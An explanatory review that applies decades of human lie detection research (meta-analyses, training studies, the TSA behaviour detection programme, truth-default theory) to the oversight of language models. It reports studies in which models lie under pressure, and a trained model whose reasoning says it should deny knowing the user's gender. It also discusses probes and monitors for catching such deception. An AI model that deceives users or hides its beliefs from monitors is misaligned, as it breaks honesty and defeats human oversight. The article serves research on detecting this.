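# What Human Lie Detection Research Implies for Overseeing Deceptive AI

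## What counts as a lie, and how is skill at detecting one measured?

Lie detection is trying to tell whether someone believes what they are saying. Psychologists have studied it experimentally since the 1940s, mostly by asking people to judge short statements from strangers. Graham notes in *Deception detection research* that there are now over 1,250 published articles on deception. Researchers have more recently begun asking the same question about artificial intelligence. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write software and operate computers with little supervision, and the people responsible for them often have to rely on a model's own account of what it did. If that account can be false in the way a human lie is false, decades of research on human liars may help. How much of it applies is an open question, because AI systems differ from human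 suspects in ways that could make oversight either easier or harder.

### Lies, errors and omissions

The most widely accepted definition of lying has four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone, and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in a cemetery, though he thinks the man is with his cousins. The prisoner has lied even though the comrade happens to be in the cemetery. Someone who repeats a falsehood they believe has made an honest error rather than lied.

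Deception means causing a false belief on purpose, by whatever means. Lying is one of them. Another is omission, where a person stays silent so that someone will go on believing something false. A third is the misleading truth. John asks Mary, his girlfriend, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. He has, but she also went out with him last night. Mary has told no lie, and if John draws the obvious conclusion she has deceived him. (If he doesn't, she has only tried to: deception has to succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie.)

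Most research on AI lie detection covers false statements but not other forms of deception. This is a gap, because a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false, as Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*.

### When a false AI output is a lie

Language models often produce false statements because their training data had a gap or because they filled one with a plausible invention. Calling these errors lies would confuse two problems with different remedies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The same output could arise in three ways. The model might still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It might have come to believe the new claim. Or it might have learned to produce those words as a reflex, with no internal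 sense of asserting something false.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 models and found that those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest about them (−0.60). A test that counted only correct answers would have ranked those models as more truthful.

Researchers disagree about how much of the human definition to keep. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief in order to get something. They doubt that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice qualifies, because it is probably not trying to get Alice to believe anything in particular. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for "knowing falsehoods",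 statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. These are easier to label, but the category does not separate reflexive falsehoods from planned ones.

Either way, someone has to establish what the model believes, and Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. The conversation itself may contain the fact, as when a test result reads "failed" and the model then reports a pass. The model may state the fact when nothing pressures it to say otherwise. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact. Researchers rely on this third kind of evidence when they build a model organism, a model trained to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal, so they can test detection methods on it.

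### The belief test

When a conversation doesn't show whether a model is lying, researchers usually ask it about the same matter twice, once neutrally and once in a setting where a false answer would serve some purpose, such as protecting an employer. If the two answers conflict, they treat the neutral one as the model's belief and the other as a possible lie.

In an example from Hopkins and colleagues, the instructions cast a model as the representative of a well-known family, responsible for its public image. When asked plainly whether one of the sons had gone to prison on criminal charges in 2021, the model said yes. The researchers then had a friendly local man ask whether the rumours were true, and the model replied that the charges had gone away and that no conviction ever went on the son's record. Ignorance can't explain the second answer, because the model had answered the plain question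 correctly.

Ren and colleagues apply the pressure first, then ask the neutral question three times, adding two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no matter. They don't count an evasive answer under pressure as a lie. They also don't count a contradiction if the model's neutral answers are inconsistent, since it had no settled belief to contradict. They exclude prompts that offer "new evidence", which might change the model's belief rather than pressure it to lie.

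Even so, the labels are rough. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model re-examine the candidate lies with all the facts, about a quarter of the labels changed. Some answers vary at random, and others may be sincere. Smith and colleagues warn that a prompt can alter a model's beliefs for the length of a conversation, and whether models hold stable beliefs at all is still disputed. A check by Ren and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. They took GPT-4o out of its role after each answer and asked whether it had told the truth, and its replies matched their labels 83.6% of the time. That is decent agreement, but it leaves many cases in which nobody can be sure the model lied.

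### The standard human experiment

Experiments on people mostly avoid this problem because the experimenter decides who lies. In *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013), 51 volunteers first filled in a survey, agreeing or disagreeing with ten opinions, such as that public places should ban smoking. Their answers served as ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether a later statement was a lie. In each round, one volunteer turned over a card that named a topic and gave an instruction to lie or tell the truth, then spoke for about 20 seconds. The others marked the statement "truth" or "lie". Half of each speaker's statements were lies, though the experimenters did not point this out. Prizes of £50 went to the most credible speaker and the most accurate judge.

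In most studies, people called senders lie or tell the truth on camera about their opinions, a film they have just watched, or a mock crime they may or may not have committed. Other people, the judges, then watch the recordings, knowing that some statements are lies but not how many. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports of such experiments. In a typical one, 41 judges each assessed 16 messages from 16 strangers, and a message lasted 52 seconds. The analysis excluded studies that gave judges training or a polygraph, and studies in which judges already knew the senders. Of the 384 groups of judges analysed, 343 saw equal numbers of lies and truths, so guessing would have scored 50%. The average accuracy across studies was about 54%.

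### Scoring a judge

That 54% is percent correct, the share of messages that a judge labels rightly. It is easy to grasp, but it hides something. Suppose two judges each hear ten truths and ten lies, and answer as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Truths called true | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lies called lies | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Percent correct | 60% | 60% |
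| All messages called true | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Judge A has a truth bias, a tendency to judge messages true more often than false regardless of whether they are true, and misses most of the lies. Judge B leans the other way, catching most of the lies but wrongly accusing six out of ten honest people. The difference would matter to most employers, but percent correct doesn't show it, so careful studies report separate rates for truths and for lies. AI researchers often average the two rates and call the result balanced accuracy.

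Percent correct also depends on the base rate, the share of messages that are lies. In two of the experiments in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, only about 25% of the messages were lies, so a participant who called every message honest would have scored about 75% without detecting any lies.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", separates skill from leaning. It uses the hit rate (the share of lies that the judge calls lies) and the false alarm rate (the share of truths that the judge calls lies). A standard function, z, converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. Then:

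d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

For Judge A this is z(0.4) − z(0.2) = −0.25 + 0.84 = 0.59. For Judge B it is z(0.8) − z(0.6) = 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59, so the two judges are equally good at telling lies from truths.

Their leaning gets a number of its own, the criterion C, which is the sum of the same two z values multiplied by −0.5. Judge A scores +0.55 and Judge B −0.55. A positive C therefore means a truth bias, which is how *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation* reads it. (Wright and colleagues print the same formula but describe the signs the wrong way round, a trap for anyone comparing studies.)

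A d′ of zero means a judge does no better than guessing. The mean d′ in the studies that Bond and DePaulo pooled was 0.24. A judge with that sensitivity and no bias toward answering "truth" or "lie" would get about 55% of messages right.

Effect size d, without the prime, is a more general statistic that gives the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. Researchers use it to measure how much a cue, meaning a feature of behaviour or wording that may differ between lies and truths, actually differs. The senders in Wright and colleagues' experiment took 4.6 seconds on average to begin a truth and 6.5 seconds to begin a lie. Their times had a standard deviation of roughly 2.6 seconds, so d is 1.9 divided by 2.6, or 0.73. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

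Researchers also use d to measure how well judges perform, and it can make their performance look better than it is. Bond and DePaulo get a d of about 0.39 for people's ability to tell lies from truths, which is larger than about 60% of the effects in social psychology that they compared it with. Yet it describes much the same performance as the unimpressive 54% accuracy. Most of the contrast arises because d is calculated here by dividing the judges' edge over guessing by how much they differ from one another. They don't differ much, so a small edge produces a respectable-looking d.

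Automated detectors usually produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a score counts as a lie. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's skill without a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen truth, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0. If three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three truths score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairings of a lie with a truth, so the AUROC is 0.78. If scores for lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, the human d′ of 0.24 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57, which allows a rough comparison between people and automated detectors.

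Hopkins and colleagues prefer AUROC to accuracy because a detector can rank statements well and still have a badly placed threshold. But an overseer has to choose a threshold, and can't tell from AUROC alone how many honest outputs the detector will flag. It helps when researchers report both AUROC and the results at a specific threshold. In one test by Hollinsworth and colleagues, a detector with an AUROC of 0.995 caught 94% of the lies at its working threshold and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest statements.

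### What an overseer of an AI can inspect

The judge in a psychology experiment can usually assess a speaker's face, voice and words. An AI system has no face, but an overseer may be able to examine its outputs, its chain of thought, its internal activity and the records of its actions.

The outputs are the answers, reports and code that the model delivers. The chain of thought is the reasoning text that the model writes before it answers or acts, and it can flatly contradict the output. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to hold a hidden belief that the user was a woman. The model used feminine forms when it translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. When the user asked what gender it thought they were, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing, then answered that it had no information.

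Internal activity means the numbers that pass through the model's network while it processes text. A probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples, can use those numbers to estimate, say, whether the model is lying. In principle, this could catch what the model never writes down. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) states formally that access to internal activity helps only to the extent that it carries relevant information missing from the written reasoning. How much of this information it carries is uncertain. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) compared detectors trained on activity from the original run with detectors trained on activity from altered versions of the transcript. The original activity improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the strongest alternatives, so much of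 what such detectors pick up may be recoverable from the text.

Records of actions are logs of the commands the system ran, the files it changed, and the results that came back. An overseer can compare the model's account with them. But *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) points out that a log shows a wrong action only after the system has taken it, whereas a probe can read internal activity beforehand.

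Human reviewers or automated monitors, which are often AI models themselves, look for signs of deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues define a monitor as any trusted system that flags particular behaviours in another model, usually a more powerful one. Some monitors check the model's chain of thought, while others check only its actions. The monitors that Hollinsworth and colleagues used for comparison gave each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Running a capable model as a monitor takes a lot of computing power, and probes need far less. Reviewers and monitors can also work in sequence. *Beyond the Black Box* proposes a system that uses a probe's reading to allow an action, block it or hold it for review, so that people spend their time on the cases the monitor has flagged.

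## How accurate are people, and do experience and training help?

Bond and DePaulo found an average accuracy of 54%, but judges recognised about 61% of truths and only 47% of lies. The analysis covers 24,483 judges and the 4,435 people they judged, in documents dated between 1941 and 2005. Police officers and other professionals do no better than other people on average. Training helps somewhat, mostly when it teaches people to examine what someone says rather than how they look.

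### The average and the spread around it

The 54% figure applies only to unaided adults who see or hear a stranger briefly and decide on the spot whether the stranger is lying. Bond and DePaulo excluded trained judges, polygraphs, and senders whom the judges already knew. They also excluded judges who were told what to watch for or could use codings made from repeated viewings, anyone under 17, senders who were playing an imaginary person, and studies in which judges saw only lies or only truths. Of the 206 documents, 73 were unpublished. Accuracy was nearly the same in these as in the published ones (53.8% against 53.2%), so journals' preference for striking results has probably not distorted the average.

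With a hit rate of 47% and a false alarm rate of 39%, the judges' pooled sensitivity was:

d′ = z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.08 + 0.28 = 0.20

If a judge's impressions of honesty followed two bell curves, one for truths and one for lies, a d′ of 0.20 would mean that the curves overlapped by about 92%. The criterion C comes out at +0.18, a mild truth bias. (The mean d′ that Bond and DePaulo give is 0.24, because they calculated it for each group of judges and then averaged. Rounding explains about half of the gap. The rest probably arises because the groups leaned towards "truth" to different degrees, and averaging their rates first blurs the separation within each group.)

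When half the statements were lies, judges were right 56% of the time when they called a statement a lie and 54% of the time when they called it truthful, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Half of the 292 groups of judges for whom Bond and DePaulo had an accuracy percentage scored between 50% and 58%, and fewer than one in seven exceeded 60%. The best group scored 73% and the worst 31%, but the extreme results come from small studies. In the largest study, 161 people judged 64 statements each and got 54.3% right. The standard deviation between studies was 6.1 percentage points, and it fell to 4.5 once Bond and DePaulo removed the variation that comes from sampling different judges.

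Studies varied more in how trusting the judges were, with a corrected standard deviation of 8.1 percentage points in the share of messages that judges called true. Groups that caught more of the lies also tended to disbelieve more of the truths (accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths had a correlation of −0.53). When a study's judges caught an unusually large share of lies, the most likely explanation is that they were suspicious of everyone.

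### Sound, motivation and conversation

Some conditions make lies easier to detect, though none that Bond and DePaulo examined makes them easy to detect. The direct comparisons in the table come from experiments that varied only the condition. The accuracy figures compare groups of studies, which may also differ in other ways.

| Condition | Advantage in direct comparisons (d) | Accuracy across studies |
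|---|---|---|
| Picture with sound, rather than silent picture | 0.44 | 54.0% against 50.5% |
| Judge has seen the sender before, rather than not | 0.24 | 54.2% against 53.4% |
| Sender motivated to be believed, rather than not | 0.17 | 53.9% against 53.4% |
| Sender unprepared, rather than prepared | 0.14 | 53.2% against 53.7% |
| Judge talks with the sender, rather than watching someone else do so | 0.08 (not significant) | 52.3% against 54.1% |

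Sound makes the most difference to accuracy. Judges who watch silent video are barely better than guessing, and they do worse than people who read a transcript (by a d of 0.28). Accuracy did not differ significantly between transcripts, sound recordings and video with sound. Only a few experiments included transcripts, but they suggest that judges get most of their useful information from the words. On this evidence, a person reviewing an AI system's text loses little by having no face or voice to go on, though even judges who had video with sound did badly.

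In experiments that varied how much senders wanted to be believed, judges separated lies from truths slightly better when the senders cared more, but across the whole literature that advantage is too small to be significant. Motivation more clearly affects how honest senders appear. Judges believed 57% of statements from unmotivated senders and 53% from motivated ones. The drop is largest in silent video, from 54% to 47%, and absent in sound recordings. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people who fear being disbelieved begin to look like the popular image of a tormented liar, whether or not they are lying.

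Talking to someone face to face doesn't seem to help either. In direct comparisons, participants in a conversation were about as accurate as observers but more trusting. Across studies, participants judged 65% of statements true, while observers judged 56% true. Bond and DePaulo think people are reluctant to imply that the person in front of them is a liar, which is one of several possible reasons people generally lean towards belief.

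### The search for gifted lie catchers

A few people could be excellent at detecting lies even though average accuracy is 54%. In 2004 the psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman reported that they had tested thousands of people and found 29 excellent judges, whom they called wizards. The idea was attractive because an organisation that could identify wizards could hire them.

A high score on a short test is weak evidence of talent. If 1,000 people guess whether each of ten statements is a lie, about 11 will get at least nine right. Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal made this point in a 2007 commentary, *On Lie Detection "Wizards"*, and calculated that chance could explain the results. They did not rule out that a wizard might exist.

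Bond and DePaulo's second analysis, *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), covered 247 samples of judges. Judges' scores differ partly because of luck, which alone produces a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points when each person judges 16 statements. Bond and DePaulo estimated how much variation luck would create and removed it. The remaining differences in ability had a standard deviation of less than one point in the percentage of lies detected. The highest scores were no higher than luck would produce in an equally large group of average judges.

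People differed in how readily they believed others, but they differed more in how honest they seemed, and some seemed honest whether or not they were lying. The outcome of a judgment depended more on the speaker's credibility than on who was judging. So an organization trying to recruit naturally gifted lie detectors for a review team would have very little to select on, at least if its test asked candidates to judge strangers from short statements.

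### Police officers and other professionals

Professionals who regularly hear lies at work, such as detectives, customs officers and judges, were not significantly more accurate than other people in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006), which covers 108 studies and 16,537 people. Their average accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 54.2% for everyone else. Accuracy was not significantly related to years of experience, age, education, gender or confidence. The result for confidence is a problem for any organisation that uses people's confidence to decide which of their judgments to trust.

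Comparisons in which professionals and laypeople judge the same messages are more informative, because neither group can benefit from easier material. Bond and DePaulo found 20 such comparisons. The difference was −0.025 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.105 to 0.055), very slightly in favour of the laypeople. This interval rules out all but a very small average advantage for professionals on this kind of task.

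Ekman's explanation is that people get too little feedback on their mistakes. An officer who lets a convincing liar go may never learn that the person lied. Alternatively, a speaker's behaviour may contain so little information about whether they are lying that even perfect feedback would not teach anyone much.

Experience may change how people judge without making them more accurate. In *He's guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) showed people videos of eight men denying involvement in a crime, four of them guilty and four innocent. The viewers were 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario, 20 untrained students, and 20 students trained in an interrogation technique. They all knew that between a quarter and three quarters of the men were lying. The investigators were no better than the students at telling the guilty from the innocent, but they were more confident. Viewers with training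 or experience were also more likely to call a denial deceptive, a tendency Meissner and Kassin named investigator bias.

The evidence that experience and training bias people toward judging messages deceptive is mixed. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) point out in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* that Meissner and Kassin's pooled analysis had only four comparisons on experience and two on training, and that some other researchers found no such bias. In studies where experts and laypeople judged the same messages, Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference between them: experts called 54% of the messages true and laypeople 56%. In their broader comparison across studies, experts were more suspicious than laypeople but still judged slightly over half of the messages true.

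A later experiment suggests that the bias, where it occurs, may be a readiness to see guilt rather than a readiness to see lies. The two usually go together, because guilty suspects lie when they deny a crime. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, separated them by using confessions. They recorded each prison inmate giving a true confession to his own crime and a false one to another inmate's crime, so each false confession had a true counterpart about the same offence. The final recording showed ten men, five confessing truthfully and five falsely. The judges were 61 students and 57 investigators, and the investigators had nearly 11 years' experience on average.

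The students judged 58.8% of the confessions correctly and the investigators 48.3%. Both groups believed about 63% of the true confessions, but the investigators also believed 67% of the false ones, compared with 46% for the students. The investigators therefore accepted more confessions overall, whereas a general readiness to suspect lying would have led them to reject more. On these averages, the students' d′ was about 0.43 and the investigators' about −0.09, so the investigators could not tell true confessions from false ones. They still rated themselves more confident than the students did (7.4 out of 10, against 6.2). Investigators with longer service were less accurate, and those trained in deception detection believed more of the false confessions.

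Ten recordings are too few to establish that students are generally more accurate than police officers, and the larger reviews do not find this. In a second experiment, Kassin and colleagues told participants in advance that half the confessions were true and half were false. This removed the investigators' lean towards guilt, but it did not improve their accuracy or lower their confidence. Similarly, warning people who review AI outputs to be more suspicious could easily lead them to flag more outputs without getting better at telling which ones are deceptive. A manager who counted only the lies they caught would then think the reviewers had become more skilled.

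### What training adds

Training improves accuracy on average. Hauch and colleagues analysed 30 studies with 3,614 participants and found that trained groups scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than untrained ones. Participants in a typical study judged about 20 statements. With 20 statements, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points in scores, so the gain is roughly four points, which would take an average judge from 54% to about 58%.

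What the training teaches matters a good deal:

| Content of training | Number of studies | Gain in accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| What the person says | 7 | 0.65 |
| A combination of methods | 9 | 0.34 |
| Gestures, gaze and voice | 10 | 0.28 |
| Feedback on right and wrong answers | 4 | 0.19 |

The most successful kind of training, verbal content training, teaches people to ask, for instance, whether an account has a logical structure and plenty of detail, such as what people said to each other. By the same rough conversion, the gain is about seven points. The gain from feedback depends on a single unusual study. Without that study, the effect is 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. This counts against the idea that experienced officers would be good at detecting lies if someone told them about their mistakes. Participants in these studies learned whether they had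 been right but not what they should have noticed.

Hauch (2015), in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, links the training results to the failure of judges who see only silent video, and concludes that language is probably the most promising place to look for signs of lying. Hauch's analysis of word-counting software found that liars and truth-tellers differed slightly on average, and that the software was far from usable in real cases.

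In the 11 studies that reported results for lies and truths separately, training improved people's recognition of lies by 0.42 standard deviations and their recognition of truths by only 0.06. Some of the improvement on lies could come from trained people calling more statements lies, but they would then be expected to misjudge more truths, and on average they did not. Programmes that taught the signs of a truthful account produced the opposite pattern, with a gain of 0.78 on truths and 0.25 on lies. All of these programmes also taught verbal content, so it is hard to say how much of their success came from attending to words and how much from looking for honesty.

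Training sessions of up to 20 minutes had no effect, while those lasting 21 minutes to an hour produced a gain of 0.39. Practice examples and a live trainer made no detectable difference.

The average gain of 0.33 is probably somewhat too high, because published studies showed a gain of 0.37 and unpublished ones 0.20. The trainees were students in about 86% of the studies and police or parole officers in only around one in ten. Results ranged from a large improvement (1.42) to a substantial decline (−0.67). The decline came from an experiment that Saul Kassin and Christina Fong published in 1999, in which students learned to judge suspects by the Reid technique, a method widely taught to American police. The trained students were less accurate and more confident than untrained students.

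Matsumoto et al. (2012) are more optimistic about training police officers. They argue that many early studies tested training poorly, because sessions lasted under an hour or taught people to look for behaviours with no proven link to lying. They cite a 2010 review of nine further studies, often with more precise methods, that found much larger gains. David Matsumoto also runs Humintell, a company that sells this kind of training. The criticism of the early studies is fair, and the results on session length support it. But Hauch and colleagues found that earlier reviews had inflated their averages by counting the same control groups repeatedly, and they found a smaller average gain in their own larger collection of studies. Even after the best category of training, people are far less accurate than anyone would want before making a serious accusation.

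### Behaviour detection at US airports

The US government has tried reading behaviour on a large scale. In October 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, began testing Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). *Aviation Security* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how specially trained officers watched passengers for behaviour and features of appearance that might mark someone as a security risk. These indicators were supposed to reveal stress, fear or deception.

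TSA began full deployment of its behavioural detection programme in the 2007 fiscal year without first validating the science behind it, and had spent about $900 million on it by November 2013, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013). GAO's auditors examined reviews covering more than 400 studies of lie detection and concluded that people who rely on behavioural signs do no better than chance or only slightly better, giving the familiar figure of 54%. Techdirt's *TSA's $1 Billion 'Behavioral Detection' Program* quotes another passage from the GAO report, about a 2008 study for the Defense Department by JASON, a group of scientific advisers. JASON found no compelling evidence that human observers could detect physiological signs of fear or nervousness from a distance in working conditions, and no scientific evidence for using such signs to infer someone's intentions.

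Researchers at TSA's parent department reported in April 2011 that some of the programme's indicators predicted high-risk outcomes, and that officers who used them identified more high-risk passengers than random selection did. GAO considered the study a useful start, but found that some of the data might be unreliable and that one of the outcome measures had problems. Officers also referred passengers for further screening at different rates, which raised doubts about whether they applied the indicators consistently.

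GAO recommended limiting the programme's funding until TSA had better evidence. The department disagreed, so GAO took the matter to Congress. TSA later cut the number of behaviour detection officers from about 3,100 to 2,600, as Washington Examiner's *Watchdog* reported, and shortened its list of indicators. By April 2017 it had cited 178 sources to support the new list. GAO examined all of them and found that most were not original research. The Fiscal Times' *TSA Agents Ferreting Out Terrorists May Be Flying Blind* reports that three of the sources offered valid evidence, which supported only eight of the 36 indicators. Later that year GAO reported that TSA still had no data on whether its behaviour detection worked. In August 2017, according to HSToday, the agency started training its screeners to use the 36 revised indicators.

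None of this independently confirms the 54%, since GAO took that number from laboratory research. Nobody established how many dangerous passengers the officers had missed, which would have been hard because such passengers are very rare and the ones who get through usually leave no record of it. The case does show how long an organisation can run a lie detection programme without learning whether it works. People who review AI systems could end up in the same position. One way to avoid this would be to plant known lies among the outputs they check and count how many the reviewers catch.

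### Would higher stakes change the result?

Critics have long objected that laboratory lies are trivial. A student who lies about a film has no reason to be afraid, but a murder suspect does, and Ekman argues that strong emotion makes a liar more likely to show signs of lying. On this view, the experiments find no expertise because the lies in them produce no emotional signs for experts to detect.

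Some evidence supports the critics. In *Detecting True Lies* (2004), Samantha Mann, Aldert Vrij and Ray Bull showed 99 British police officers clips of real suspects making statements that other evidence had confirmed or contradicted. The officers judged about 65% of the statements correctly. In 2009, O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed earlier tests of police groups and reported average accuracy of about 67% for high-stakes lies and 55% for low-stakes ones. The 65% and 67% figures are both well above 54%.

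Experience may not be the reason for these higher scores. Mann and her colleagues had no laypeople judge the same clips, so students might also have scored 65%, which still means misjudging about one statement in three. The 2009 review compared different tests that used different recordings, and some recordings may contain more obvious liars. When professionals and laypeople watch the same material, the professionals' advantage disappears.

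Bond and DePaulo also dispute the claim that researchers have studied only trivial lies. Senders in about 40% of the samples had some incentive to be believed, and some studies used lies told by murderers or during criminal interrogations. Bond and DePaulo conclude that accuracy stays within a few points of 50% for high-stakes lies as well. That conclusion may be too broad, given the police results and because few of the incentives in these experiments come close to the threat of a prison sentence. High stakes could plausibly help judges a little, but the evidence that they help experienced judges in particular is much weaker.

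A better objection is that the experiments prevent people from detecting lies as they normally would. Judges can't pause to investigate, and they rarely know what the sender stands to gain. Aamodt and Custer note that in ordinary life people often suspect a lie because the story makes no sense or conflicts with what the same person or somebody else said earlier. Bond and DePaulo make a similar concession about their own data, citing research in which people described how they had discovered a lie. Hardly anyone mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. Most had found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or a third party.

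## Why do people tend to believe what they are told, and what follows when lies are rare?

People often discover a lie long after hearing it, partly because they seldom wonder at the time whether it is one. Even judges in experiments, who know that some of the statements are lies, call about 57% of all statements true. This truth bias makes them more accurate on truths than on lies. When half the statements are lies, the gap in accuracy is twice the amount by which the share of "true" answers exceeds 50%. A share of 57% therefore gives a gap of 14 percentage points, which matches the 61% accuracy on truths and 47% on lies that Bond and DePaulo found.

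People judge truths more accurately than lies, a gap researchers call the veracity effect. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, communication researcher Timothy Levine credits the idea to Hee Sun Park, who was a master's student at the time. Levine concludes that the overall accuracy measured in a study depends on how many of its messages were lies, so the figure doesn't carry over to settings where lies are more or less common.

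### The truth default

Levine explains people's tendency to believe what they are told with truth-default theory. *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* traces the theory to a 1990 experiment by Levine and Steven McCornack, in which even the people they had made most suspicious believed more than they doubted. Levine first blamed lazy thinking, but later came to see belief as a sensible policy that usually leads to the right answer. Levine then replaced "bias" with "default" in the theory's name, partly because "bias" sounds like a fault.

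By default, listeners take a message at face value, without considering whether the speaker is honest, until something triggers doubt. The trigger may be a warning or an apparent motive to lie. In lie detection experiments, it is usually the researcher asking people whether each speaker is lying. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that without such a prompt, people catch almost no lies as they happen. For example, many psychology experiments use research assistants who pose as participants, and the real participants almost never suspect them.

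*Documenting the Truth-Default* (Clare and Levine, 2019) found that people seldom assess honesty unless someone prompts them to. Spontaneous doubts are hard to measure, because asking people whether they thought about honesty makes them think about it. People do sometimes question honesty in ordinary life, and *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment* (Clare, 2014) suggested that a personal stake in the outcome might be one cause. If unprompted doubt is as rare elsewhere as it is in the laboratory, then people notice far fewer than 47% of the lies in everyday conversation, because the judges who caught 47% knew they were supposed to look for lies.

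An experiment that Graham describes suggests that people are much more likely to believe a statement when they don't see a motive for lying. Levine gave students a chance to cheat at a trivia game for money, then recorded an interviewer asking them whether they had cheated. Some of the honest students later recorded false confessions. Another 127 students judged the recordings and believed 95% of the true confessions and 88% of the false ones, presumably because they saw little reason for anyone to confess falsely. They believed only 56% of the honest denials and 47% of the dishonest ones.

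*How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* reports a related result for three statements about sexual harassment. (CBCA, or criteria-based content analysis, scores an account for features that truthful accounts tend to have, such as detail.) Most people without background information judged all three statements truthful. Learning of a motive to lie made people more doubtful, except when the statement was high quality.

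It usually makes sense to believe people because most of what they say is honest. In one survey that Graham reviews, 1,000 American adults reported an average of 1.65 lies in the previous 24 hours. Most people hardly lie, and the few who lie a great deal raise the average. Respondents may also have under-reported their lies. But even in Levine's cheating game, where students had money to gain and then something to hide, only about 22% of roughly 500 players lied.

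Levine adds in *When to believe lies* that communication would slow down if people had to judge whether every message was true. But Levine recommends trust where most messages are honest and being fooled does little harm, and suspicion where lies are common or dangerous.

### Rival explanations

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, drawing on the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, made the stronger claim that people cannot understand a statement without initially believing it. They may reject it a moment later, but that takes time and effort, so someone who is distracted before rejecting it should go on believing it. On this account, even an advance warning cannot prevent the initial belief.

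The psychologist Chris Street thinks people have no such default. In *ALIED* (short for "Adaptive Lie Detector"), Street (2015) argues that people prefer evidence about the particular statement, such as a confession that it is false. When that evidence is weak, they guess from what they know about the situation. Most people tell the truth most of the time, so the guess is usually "true". The theory predicts that someone who expects salespeople to lie will guess "lie" just as easily when listening to one.

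Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, tested this with 80 participants, who judged whether players of a trivia game were lying when they denied having cheated. The researchers had invented the players, so they could set how informative each behaviour was. Participants first learned from repeated examples how often players who showed a given behaviour, such as a higher-pitched voice, were telling the truth. This might be 80% of the time for one behaviour and 50% for another, which made the second useless as a guide.

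The researchers then told some participants that the game had been easy, so most players had no need to cheat. They told the others that it had been so hard that most players must have cheated. When the behaviour was uninformative, participants who thought the game was easy answered "truth" 67% of the time, compared with 41% for those who thought it was hard. The more informative the behaviour was, the less their answers depended on what they had been told about the game.

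This is good evidence that the tendency to believe can reverse. It is weaker evidence against Levine's theory than it seems, because participants had to choose "lie" or "truth" on every trial, whereas the default describes people who haven't been asked whether someone is lying. Reading that an invented player had a higher-pitched voice is also very different from listening to someone speak.

If belief comes first, as Gilbert argued, disbelief should take more effort, so it should be slower and become less common when people are busy with something else. Street cites experiments in which people reached "lie" judgments as quickly as "truth" judgments. In another experiment, suspicious people judged about as many statements to be lies with a second task to do as without one. These results count against Gilbert's account but may not count against Levine's truth-default theory, since Street concedes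 that the theory is unclear about whether doubting takes more effort.

Street's main objection to truth-default theory is that its list of triggers is open-ended. Whenever someone doubts a statement, a defender of the theory can say that something triggered the doubt. A better test would vary the share of lies in a setting where people expect them. Street predicts that judges in that setting will lean towards answering "lie", so their accuracy will rise as lies become more common. If they had a fixed lean towards belief instead, their accuracy would fall.

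Street also reports that people show less truth bias, or none, when they can answer "unsure". So some of the "true" answers in ordinary experiments are probably guesses by people who couldn't abstain. An "unsure" option is easy to add to any review form, though reducing reviewers' bias won't necessarily make them more accurate.

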